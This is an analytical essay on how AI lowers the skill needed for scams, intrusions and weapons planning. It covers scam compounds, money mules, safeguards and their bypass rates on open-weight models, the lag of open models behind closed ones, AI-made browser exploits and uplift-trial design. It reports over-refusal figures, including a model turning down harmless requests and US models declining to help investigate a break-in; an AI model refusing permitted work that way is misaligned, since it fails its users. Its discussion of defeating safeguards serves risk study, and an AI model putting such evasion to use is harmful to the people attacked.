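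The evidence about written English is better. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined two sets of tools used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One translated over 100 languages and included a role-playing chatbot. A scammer with little education could give the chatbot facts about an industry and get help posing as an expert. The other handled conversations on 15 platforms, wrote automatic replies and passed victims from one scammer to the next.

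The gangs have been recruiting from more countries, even though such tools should make a worker's own languages matter less. Scam compounds in Southeast Asia, the guarded sites where many of these workers live, first took people from China and other Chinese-speaking countries. By 2025, the UN's drugs and crime office had counted workers from 56 countries, according to Fortune (2025). This could mean either that the gangs still wanted native speakers or that translation software let them recruit wherever people were easiest to deceive.

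Hiring for video calls gives clearer evidence. Victims of romance scams eventually want to see the person they have been writing to, so scam compounds advertise for "AI models", real people who take these calls while software replaces their faces. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (March 2026) describes people who handle dozens or even hundreds of calls a day.

Face-swapping software provides the right face, but somebody still has to flirt, react and answer questions. AI has created this job, because without the software a gang would have to find a performer who resembled the stolen photographs. One performer can now play many characters, so each gang needs fewer people with this skill but may be willing to pay them well.

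Frank on Fraud's *Scam Models For Solo Pig Butchering Operators Available* mentions human models who ask for as much as $6,000 a month. ("Pig butchering" is another name for romance-baiting scams.) At that price, a model working 25 days a month would cost $2.40 a call at 100 calls a day, or $8 a call at 30. The $6,000 is an asking price, and few models may get it, but a gang could easily afford it if a single victim might send thousands of dollars. As with the specialists who close these scams, the models' high pay doesn't show that AI is bad at the work.

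The same article describes a service that rents out real women by monthly subscription for video calls and voice recordings. It is advertised to scammers who work alone, with the promise "You can be your own boss." These scams still require acting ability, but the scammer can hire someone else who has it. If solo scammers become more common, people might attribute the increase to AI when rental services like this one caused it.

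Some scammers have gone back from artificial faces to real ones. Frank on Fraud's *Beautiful Scammers For Hire. Will Travel Too* describes models who offer calls, identity checks and meetings in person, and suggests that scammers want more realism because the public has learned their tricks. Hughes and colleagues found similar reasoning on the forums among people who sold sexual conversations online. One advised a seller who worked with a real woman to emphasise that she was real and raise the price, since customers could always pay less for "the chatters from the Philippines". When AI makes ordinary conversation cheap, a person who can prove they are human may become more valuable.

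### Why compounds still use people

Part of the largest workforce in online fraud is held captive. Fortune cites a 2023 UN report estimating that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia may be held and forced to run online scams. Managers confiscate passports and beat people who don't perform.

The number of workers is a poor measure of what AI can do, because forced labour was still cheaper than the models when Gressel and colleagues interviewed insiders. The insiders described bosses charging workers inflated prices for necessities and even billing one for "breathing seaside air". Gangs may keep people in jobs that AI could already do, then replace them quickly if model prices fall further or police raids make it riskier to hold thousands of people in one place.

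Meanwhile, AI is changing who in the compound needs skill. Gressel and colleagues learned that some managers were distributing libraries of successful prompts, such as an instruction to translate a message in a warm, affectionate tone. A worker who copies these prompts needs less judgement, because a manager has already worked out what to ask for. C4ADS found that one of the tools it studied used more than 20 AI models to report on workers' behaviour and on changes in their targets' emotions, probably to check whether the workers were meeting their quotas. A supervisor could then notice that a victim was losing interest even if the worker missed it.

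A few gangs were also testing software that let one worker talk to several victims at once. If this doubles the number of victims each worker can handle, a compound can halve its staff or cheat twice as many people. A gang with plenty of captive workers has no obvious reason to cut staff, so the number of workers could stay the same while the labour behind each fraud fell by half.

### Getting the money out

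Stealing money electronically is of little use if the bank can take it back. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, argued that this was why criminals with huge numbers of stolen bank passwords emptied so few accounts. The criminals lacked money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on, often believing they have found a genuine job.

The argument starts from a US rule that makes banks refund customers for unauthorised electronic transfers. If a password were enough to send money in a way nobody could trace or reverse, any customer could send her savings to a secret account, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks would quickly lose large sums to their own customers, so they must make sure they can reverse transfers that need only a password.

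Thieves use mules to turn a reversible transfer into an irreversible one. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100 by a service such as Western Union. The mule signs for this second payment in person, so it can't be reversed. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The mule loses $8,100, which the thief keeps.

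Stolen passwords are far easier to get than mules, most of whom handle only one transfer. Over ten days, researchers saw one network of infected computers collect 8,310 banking passwords, a rate of about 300,000 a year. Using them all would take roughly 300,000 mules. Florêncio and Herley also cite Cisco's estimate that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every available mule. At that ratio, an AI tool that stole ten times as many passwords would add almost nothing to the thieves' income, but doubling the number of mules could double it.

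Prices seemed to confirm this. Criminals offered stolen credentials for at most about 5% of the money in the accounts. Nobody would sell for so little if emptying the accounts were easy. Florêncio and Herley warn that these were asking prices and that no published study had observed an actual sale, but if real prices were lower, their conclusion would be stronger.

The security journalist Brian Krebs objected that the main victims were small businesses, which the refund rule doesn't protect (jabenninghoff, 2012, *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*). This matters a great deal for who bears the loss, but less for the bottleneck, because banks often reversed those transfers too. In one $2 million theft from a small company, banks recovered $1.8 million.

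AI could ease the shortage of money mules, since recruiting them takes persuasion. A model can write a plausible job offer, answer an applicant's questions and stress that the first payment is urgent. Criminals might also use fake identity documents and deepfaked video to open accounts without a mule, and Hughes and colleagues found forum users discussing deepfakes for getting past identity checks. But banks freeze suspicious accounts quickly, so criminals would need a constant supply of new ones, and each fake would have to pass the bank's checks.

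There was little sign of such a change on Dread by January 2026. AI first came up in the laundering community in February 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, and only five posts or comments there mentioned it. Posts in that community also drew an average of 5.9 replies, the most for any stage of fraud, compared with 4.5 overall. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that laundering problems vary so much that people need detailed advice. If so, a good chatbot could eventually give it, and they expect any substantial use of AI in carrying out fraud to appear in the laundering community first.

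They also argue that cashing out is a separate trade, because only 259 accounts were active in both the banking and laundering communities, compared with about 892 expected by chance. But they expected almost the same overlap between the laundering and hacking communities, even though the hacking community had seven times as many users as the banking one, so their calculation doesn't seem to account for community size. Based on the number of users in each community, chance alone would produce an overlap of only about 140 between banking and laundering. This simple estimate ignores the tendency of busy users to join more communities, but it still casts doubt on the idea that the two groups avoid each other.

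Criminals can also get around the shortage of mules. In a romance-baiting scam, the victims send cryptocurrency to the fake investment site themselves. No bank can simply reverse that payment, so the scammer doesn't need a mule to make it irreversible, though hiding where the money went still takes work. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion through scam-linked cryptocurrency accounts in four years. The scarcity of mules therefore protects people much better against password theft than against scams that deceive victims over time, which AI is already helping criminals carry out.

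## How long do safeguards and restricted access keep unskilled people out?

The scarcity of money mules happens to protect bank customers. Companies that run AI models try to create a similar obstacle deliberately, with safeguards that put back some of the difficulty the model would otherwise remove. The operator can know less about the crime but needs more persistence, time or money, or a respectable identity. The safeguards work only until the operator can get an equally good model without them.

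### What safeguards demand of a novice

Refusals hinder novices more than experts, because an expert can do a refused step unaided, while a novice may not know whether the step was necessary. Many participants who had AI access in the RAND trial encountered refusals. If each refusal made 30% of the remaining novices give up, about a third would still be trying after three refusals.

Refusals also obstruct people with good reasons to ask. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection's model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful test requests but answered only 81.5% of harmless ones. One stage of its safety training increased refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and cut answers to harmless ones by 10.5%. A later stage partly reversed both changes. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,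 used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in because leading US models had declined to help.

A banned operator has to get a new account and loses any work in progress. This is a smaller setback for someone who needed one answer than for someone in the middle of a long operation, although the illegal resale of model access makes accounts easier to replace. Bans also leave the company with records, which is how Anthropic could study 832 bans.

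OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. These identity checks don't test skill, but they restore some of the screening that Schneier credits to professional training, because a stranger with no employer or track record can't get access.

The strictest option is to withhold a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes company policies as "if-then" commitments. If a model crosses one threshold of dangerous ability, only verified users get it, and if it crosses a higher one, the company may not release it publicly. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from public release because it was the first model that could build sophisticated computer attacks from start to finish on its own. Just Security reports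 that Anthropic gave 11 founding partners and 40 other organisations access through Project Glasswing, along with $100 million in usage credits.

Safeguards on open-weight models are often much weaker. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's Chinese developer, Z.ai. But SaferAI, a non-profit, also found weak safeguards in the earlier GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive cyber or risky biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

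### How far behind are open-weight models?

The protection therefore depends heavily on how long open-weight models take to catch up. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) measures the gap with an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time, scored 160, between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models of October scored 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

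UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared release dates instead. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as a closed model released four months earlier, but on a simulated 32-step attack it matched only a model almost seven months older. The ability to carry out long attacks matters more to an unskilled operator, because an agent that stalls halfway needs a person to step in. The institute considers the long-attack comparison the weaker of the two because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

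Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) derives the lag between open and closed models from the length of the tasks they can finish half the time. The best closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and their task length was doubling every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, so the lag was 0.8 × 5.5, or 4.4 months. Open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months, and if both rates continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, and other measurements don't show such a steady convergence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The most recent figure is from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which calculates how many days open models were behind earlier frontier scores.

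| Published | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability (Epoch AI) | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | Long simulated attacks (UK AISI) | Almost 7 months |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity index (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
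| December 2026 | General ability (Raschka) | 93 days |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because people measure it at different times. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, about five months after closed models had reached its level. By mid-October no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to six or seven months. It shrinks whenever a strong open model comes out. The lag at release is the relevant number for someone waiting for an open model with a particular ability.

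### One ability, from a closed model to a novice

Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks is a good test case for how long restricted access keeps unskilled people out. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it. GLM-5.3 is only a rough equivalent because it scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview.

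Somebody then has to package the model so that an unskilled person can use it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) gives an idea of what this costs. The researchers had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and it produced working attacks on all six versions of the browser they tried. Research and preparation cost more than $100,000, but after that each attack cost only about $1,000. A criminal who did this work once and shared it with 1,000 customers would have to recover about $100 from each. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying the same approach on Google Chrome, but it failed.

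| Stage | Date | Time since first appearance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model has the ability | 7 April 2026 | None | Recorded date |
| A roughly equivalent open-weight model is available | Late August 2026 | Almost 5 months | Recorded dates, approximate match |
| A skilled team reports a repeatable attack | End of October 2026 | Almost 7 months | Recorded date |
| A novice can use the open model through existing software | Late August 2026 | Almost 5 months | Assumes no extra packaging |
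| A novice can run a purpose-built package | Late November 2026 | Almost 8 months | Assumes 3 months of packaging |
| The same, if GLM-5.3 is too weak and the next open model is good enough | February 2027 | 10 months | Assumes the match and the packaging time |

Nobody has measured how long the last step takes. It could take no time, because ARTEX, which accepts any model, was already public when GLM-5.3's weights came out. But a new kind of attack may need its own package. The three-month figure is a guess, based loosely on the two months between the release of the weights and Epoch AI's report. The final row is for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its weights were due in early November, and Ament and colleagues thought it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

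Novices never had to wait for AI that could help them carry out simpler attacks. In the RAND retest, agents running ordinary commercial models solved every challenge. Novices have to wait only for abilities that companies withhold or successfully guard.

An operator who wants to run a model without relying on any company may have to wait longer, because GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year, which here would mean by about April 2027. Renting a larger machine or paying a hosting service is quicker. Hosting services may also do little to block misuse; no provider's safeguards interrupted the Firefox experiments.

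### What falling prices change

Even when an AI ability is available, a high price still keeps some people from using it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate by David Roodman and Luke Emberson that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter for three years, or roughly 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $1,000 attack would cost $530 after three months, $79 after a year and $6 after two years.

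Other estimates vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.23-fold on another. At these rates, the $1,000 attack would cost between $41 and $310 after a year. None of these rates comes from real attacks.

UK AISI's cyber tests provide a rough check on the 13-fold annual rate, which implies a 2.4-fold cost difference over four months. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the closed model from four months earlier cost $15.17, a 2.5-fold difference. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than a closed model released five months before it, a much larger difference than the rate implies. But the tasks that both models always solve are the easy ones, and using a cheaper model saves no money on tasks it can't finish.

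Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to many intrusions, since all the challenges in the RAND retest cost less than $20 in fees. It matters more for crimes that need AI to work for thousands of hours, such as the scams that still relied on forced labour. If AI cost five times as much as a forced labourer and its price fell 13-fold a year, it would become cheaper than the labourer in less than eight months.

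### How Reflection weighed the release of Beam

An open-weight developer has to settle these questions before release because it can't take the model back. Reflection assessed Beam's marginal risk, meaning whether it would add to the risk that already existed. It rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. By its definition, a Limited model doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or materially expand the threats compared with similar open models.

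That is why Reflection compared Beam with the open-weight Kimi K3 in its planning exercise with novices. The exercise was too small for firm conclusions, so the knowledge tests are stronger support for releasing Beam. On a molecular biology test, Beam answered 48.5% of questions correctly and came eighth of 13 open models. Kimi K3 scored 59.3%, so a person looking for biological advice could already download a more knowledgeable model.

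A model can have a lot of relevant knowledge and still be rated Limited if other released models already have as much. Beam, for example, scored well above the 33% that Reflection gives as a reference for human experts. A series of such releases can add up to a large change. Suppose novices succeed at some harmful task 10% of the time, and each new open model raises this by two percentage points. After five releases the success rate would have doubled, though every developer could reasonably call its own contribution small. To notice this, developers would have to keep comparing novices who have AI with novices who have only the internet, as Hong and colleagues did.

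### How to use the delay

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, in 2025 described the period between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". She doubted that governments could permanently stop such abilities from spreading, and thought society should use the delay to strengthen its defences. On this view, a six-month restriction can succeed if people use the time to prepare.

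Anthropic justified withholding Mythos Preview in similar terms. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the company's prediction that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived. That is substantial for a delay of less than five months, although finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the repair. In jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, a software developer also wants to use the remaining time and calls deploying the fixes the hard part.

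Publishing a fix can even help attackers until users receive it, as the Firefox experiments showed. GLM-5.3 needed at most 48 hours to turn a published fix into an attack, while Firefox and Chrome deliver updates weekly. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they can deliver them. The researchers also reported an unpublished flaw that the attacks had relied on. Firefox's developers fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

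Schneier is more pessimistic about restrictions. He wrote on Schneier on Security that guardrails won't work in the long term because open models won't have any. He thinks having models report malicious requests to the authorities fails for similar reasons and might gain "a few months at best". He also doesn't think developers can remove only the dangerous ability, since a model that can find flaws to repair can also find flaws to attack. The scores of October 2026 contradict his claim that small open models are "just as good" as the best closed ones. But his conclusion requires only that open models reach a dangerous level eventually, and for many attacks they already have. Uren (2026) drew the same conclusion in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

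Still, a delay of a few months can help a lot. It recurs with each generation of models, so as long as open models trail closed ones, defenders get the newest abilities before novices do. Waiting also lets a company keep its options open, since it can't recall a model once it's published. And some people who would misuse AI on impulse will lose interest within six months.

Restrictions also shut out some defenders, because somebody has to choose who gets access. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that makers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few companies controlling them. This is a fair complaint about Project Glasswing, which began with about 50 organisations, many of them among the world's largest technology companies. A small hospital benefits only when a supplier fixes the software it uses and someone at the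 hospital installs the update.

By October, incident responders were overworked amid a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, according to Lambert (2026) in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He thinks this looks like "the system working" as more people join the effort to patch the internet, and he expects the rise in reported vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. If he is right, defenders will still be fixing the flaws that one generation of models found when the next generation reaches the public.

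## How can the decline of the barrier be measured?

The release date of a model shows when an ability became available, but not how many people can use it. To find that out, researchers have to measure people and models together. Four quantities would give them most of what they need:

- the skill threshold at a stated success rate, which shows who can carry out an attack
- operator hours per success, which show how many attacks one person can carry out
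- human interventions per operation, which show how much the operator still has to notice and decide
- total cost per success, which shows who can afford it

The hours counted for each success have to include time spent on failed attempts. If 20 novices each spend eight hours on an attack and four succeed, the attack took 40 hours per success, even if those four needed only five hours each. Speed figures that cover only the people who finished, like those from the RAND hacking trial, can't show the hours per success.

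Hours are also harder to record when an agent does the work. Some software developers in a trial by METR (2026) had trouble reporting their time because they worked on other things while the agent ran. The operator's labour is the time they spend paying attention, which may be a small part of the time the job takes.

A count of human interventions is of little use unless it records what each one required. In their retest of the RAND challenges, Sperisen and colleagues intervened only to deal with frozen processes, which almost anyone could do. Spotting that a stolen password is fake also counts as one intervention, but it takes more knowledge. Cost estimates should include failed attempts and a share of any preparation, since an attack that costs $1,000 to repeat may have cost $100,000 to develop.

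### A curve for skill

A simple formula links an operator's skill to the chance of success:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*s* − *θ*)))

Here *s* is the operator's skill, *θ* (theta) is the skill at which half of all attempts succeed with a given generation of AI, and *a* is how steeply the success rate rises with skill around that point. The notation exp means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. Designers of school and aptitude tests use the same curve to compare people who answered different questions.

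In the invented example below, skill runs from 0 to 10, *a* is 1, and each generation of AI lowers *θ* by three points.

| Operator | Skill | No AI (*θ* = 7) | First generation (*θ* = 4) | Second generation (*θ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 0.7% | 12% | 73% |
| Hobbyist | 5 | 12% | 73% | 98% |
| Expert | 10 | 95% | 99.8% | 99.99% |

The novice gains 11 percentage points from the first generation and 61 from the second, although the threshold fell equally far each time. The expert gains less than five points from the first and almost nothing from the second, because someone who nearly always succeeds has little room to improve. Researchers who tested only experts would conclude that the second generation made no difference.

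A trial with novices can also miss a fall in the threshold if the task is hard enough. If *θ* falls from 13 to 10, a novice's chance of success stays below 0.1%, and no trial of realistic size would detect the change. Another three-point fall would raise the chance to only 0.7%, but two more after that would raise it to 73%. The harder attack chains in the RAND trial, which almost nobody finished, may have been too hard for the trial to detect a fall in the threshold.

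The skill required depends on the success rate a person needs. With *a* at 1, the threshold for a 90% chance of success is 2.2 points above *θ*, and the threshold for a 1% chance is 4.6 points below it. After the first generation, someone who has a single chance and wants to be 90% sure of success needs a skill of 6.2, while a scammer who is content with one success in a hundred needs no skill.

The formula assumes that enough skill makes success almost certain, so if alert defenders stop 40% of even the best attackers, we have to multiply the whole curve by 0.6. The formula also becomes less useful once an agent does everything, because success then hardly depends on the operator and the curve is nearly flat. Cost and the number of interventions are more informative at that point.

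### What counts as a novice

A single number for skill also hides differences between people. Someone may know nothing about biology but be very good at getting answers out of AI. Zhang's taxonomy of possible attackers has six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Equipment has four levels and the others have five. The levels for time run from less than 24 hours to more than six months, and those for money from under $1,000 to over $10 million.

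That makes 12,500 possible combinations, far too many to test. The scheme is useful because researchers have to say which combination they are testing. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers as of April 2026 and found that many don't specify one. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no particular attacker for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them.

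Magic, an AI company, defined one threat unusually precisely, as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. OpenAI defines a "novice" as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which would exclude the English and philosophy graduates who count as novices in some biology trials. Two companies could therefore report opposite results for "novices" after testing equally capable models.

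### What trials cost and where they go wrong

Randomised trials are the most direct way to measure uplift, but they are slow and expensive. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Luca Righetti, who helped run it, wrote in his reflections for METR that four new frontier models came out during the trial.

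Righetti thinks money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a large operation well. By his figures, LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. He proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. He accepts that this leaves some risk unmeasured for months, but only where a company can still tighten its safeguards afterwards. An open-weight model would therefore need its trial before release.

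He also points out that most of the costs are fixed, so giving participants another model is easy. But if everyone in the AI group can use every model, the trial can't show which one helped. Testing each model in a separate group would require many more participants.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 set of 33 guidelines, recommends a much stricter standard of evidence for new claims. Chance alone should produce a difference as large as the one observed less than once in 200 times, instead of the usual once in 20. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 20% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a trial needs about 80 people per group by the usual standard and nearly 140 by the stricter one. Finding out whether novices gain more than experts takes roughly four times as many people. The RAND trial had 157 participants, so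 it could hardly have settled whether novices gain more.

The stricter standard prevents false alarms, but it makes a real danger easier to miss unless the trial is larger. The guidelines also suggest equivalence testing, which may suit safety decisions better. Researchers decide beforehand how much uplift would be too small to matter, then check whether they can rule out anything bigger. Hong and colleagues could not have ruled out that AI more than doubles the chance of success at a typical task.

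A control group without AI is also becoming harder to maintain. METR first found that AI made experienced developers 19% slower in early 2025. When it repeated the experiment from August 2025, between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The new experiment estimated time savings of 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, though both estimates were compatible with no saving. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because developers had held back the tasks that would have shown it.

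For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such trials, who described several related problems. Keeping a control group away from AI is harder than keeping one away from a trial drug, because anyone can open a chatbot. Some researchers lend participants restricted laptops, or let them admit to cheating afterwards without penalty so that the researchers can exclude their data. The AI can also change during the study. One interviewee noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests while the team was still designing its experiment.

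Another interviewee thought that trials often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they would use it a few years after a model's release. Someone new to AI may gain very little from it today but a lot after six months of practice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, discusses training both groups in a trial to use AI. Participants often use AI less than researchers expect, but some rely on it too much, and a short course may not teach them when to doubt it.

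### Counting the people who pass a danger line

The average score on a test of attack planning can rise only slightly even when AI greatly increases the number of novices who can write a workable plan. Suppose 100 novices take the test, and a plan needs 80 points out of 100 to be workable. AI might raise their average score only from 30 to 34 while raising the number who reach 80 from one to six.

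Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set pass and fail criteria before looking at the results. Their main test compares the scores of groups with and without AI, rather than counting people who cross a danger line, as the framework's name might suggest. They count the difference as "material uplift" if it is statistically significant and covers at least 10% of the scale. Some secondary criteria use shares, such as whether experts rate at least 10% of the AI-assisted plans as expert-level.

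Researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tested an unreleased model on 527 people. Participants in the biology part had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the subject. Some planned an imaginary attack with the model from the start. Others planned without it on the first day, and some of them returned on a second day to improve their plans with it. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

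In all four weapons categories, enough plans reached expert level to pass that criterion, from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry, but only the radiological category showed material uplift over public tools. The expert-level criterion covers only plans written with AI, so it doesn't measure what the same people would have managed without AI. Reporting only the expert-level result would have made the model look more dangerous than the comparison suggests.

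The second-day comparison also has a weakness, because nobody spent a second day improving a plan without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. Gupta and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring uplift in plans written from scratch as well. Because the criteria were fixed, Amazon could also repeat the test after changing the model's training and filters, and the model no longer exceeded the criteria. No one carried out any of the plans, so the scores depend on experts' guesses about what would work.

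Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a good study should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing for uplift with a single yes or no. A description is more useful for predicting what the next model will change, because it shows which mistakes stopped people in the study. A company deciding whether to release a model still needs a yes or no at some point.

Researchers need a large sample to count accurately how many people get past the barrier, because few novices may do so. In a small trial, they can also count completed steps, as Che and colleagues did.

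### Testing the model without the person

Tests of a model alone are much cheaper to repeat, but they can be wrong in either direction about what a person would achieve with it. Suppose the model gets a task right with probability *m*. The person keeps a right answer with probability *k* and repairs a wrong one with probability *r*. Together they succeed with probability

*mk* + (1 − *m*)*r*

If the model alone succeeds 60% of the time (*m* = 0.6), a novice who keeps 60% of its right answers and repairs 5% of its wrong ones succeeds only 38% of the time. An expert who keeps 95% and repairs 40% succeeds 73% of the time. If a better model raises *m* to 0.9, the novice reaches about 55%, but the expert reaches only 89.5%, slightly below the model's own score, because a better model leaves fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil.

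This helps explain why models working alone often beat the novices who used them in the biology tests by Zhang and colleagues. It also shows how an agent that acts on its own answers can lower the skill threshold without any new knowledge, though its mistakes may go unnoticed.

UK AISI's "time horizons" are the closest existing benchmark to a skill threshold, because they include a success rate. A time horizon is the estimated length of the cyber tasks an agent can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. For the later estimate, the agent was assumed to process at most 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that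 models read and write), but a criminal with more money could let it process more.

The institute also runs successive models through the same simulated networks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the OpenAI model completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts. Using the same task makes models comparable, but with only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

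Fixed tasks eventually become too easy. Sperisen and colleagues think practice machines without defenders are close to that point and want tests in which people try to detect and stop the attack. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

Hacking contests have more participants but less experimental control. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest with 958 human teams and 120 teams using AI agents. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams overall, but at 1.69 times the rate among the top 5% of teams. The skill curve predicts this smaller advantage at the top. However, teams chose whether to use AI, and better organised teams may have been more likely to use it.

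Comparisons between years are even harder to interpret. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that two teams solved every challenge in its 2024 contest, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026, but the number and mix of challenges also changed. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* describes a contest where novices began to solve long-standing types of challenge faster, and gives AI as the most plausible main cause. In 2026, some entrants used agents that submitted wrong answers faster than any person could type. The organisers can't say how much of the change AI caused, because they know of no group that worked without it.

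### What incident counts leave out

Records of real crimes avoid the artificial setting of a trial, but they omit the number of people who tried, which is needed to calculate a success rate. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts in a month and 5% succeed. Victims notice half of the successful attempts, and investigators recognise the use of AI in a tenth of those, so the official count is 25. If investigators learn to recognise AI in three-tenths of cases, the count triples to 75 even though the attackers haven't changed.

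Calculating a success rate for unskilled people would require combining AI companies' records of operators' requests with victims' records of the damage, because neither group usually has both. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity, which could start to connect these records. The database would still leave out people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

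Others besides security companies have an interest in the counts. An AI company looks responsible when it announces bans, but not when it admits it failed to catch someone. Police lose little by warning people too early. Victims may keep quiet to avoid embarrassment, which lowers the counts. Sellers' claims and asking prices in criminal markets aren't neutral either.

### Why the sources disagree

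Much of the disagreement about the skill barrier disappears when we compare what each source actually observed.

| Evidence | AI in use | People observed | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial by Aguirre and colleagues | Chatbots, September 2025 to January 2026 | Novice and technical volunteers | Attacks completed within eight hours |
| Retest by Sperisen and colleagues | An agent, as of April 2026 | The researchers themselves | The same challenges |
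| Forum study by Hughes and colleagues | Mostly chatbots and coding assistants, up to December 2025 | People who post on underground forums | What they wrote about AI |
| Anthropic's banned accounts | Claude, March 2025 to March 2026 | People the company caught | A score for threat, help and possible damage |
| FBI's November alert | ARTEX, summer and autumn 2026 | Attackers in known incidents | Break-ins and what the tool makes possible |

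The two most reassuring sources, the trial and the forum study, are mainly about chatbots, while the most worrying ones, the retest and the FBI's alert, are about agents. That difference probably explains more of the disagreement than any flaw in the research, because the retest used the same challenges as the trial and reversed its result within months.

The measurements also cover different people. In the invented example, the first generation of AI takes a hobbyist from 12% to 73% but leaves a novice at 12%. A study of hobbyists would find that the barrier had collapsed, while a study of novices would find it mostly intact, and both would be right. The forum study may include many people at either level, and police rarely learn whether they are dealing with a hobbyist or a novice.

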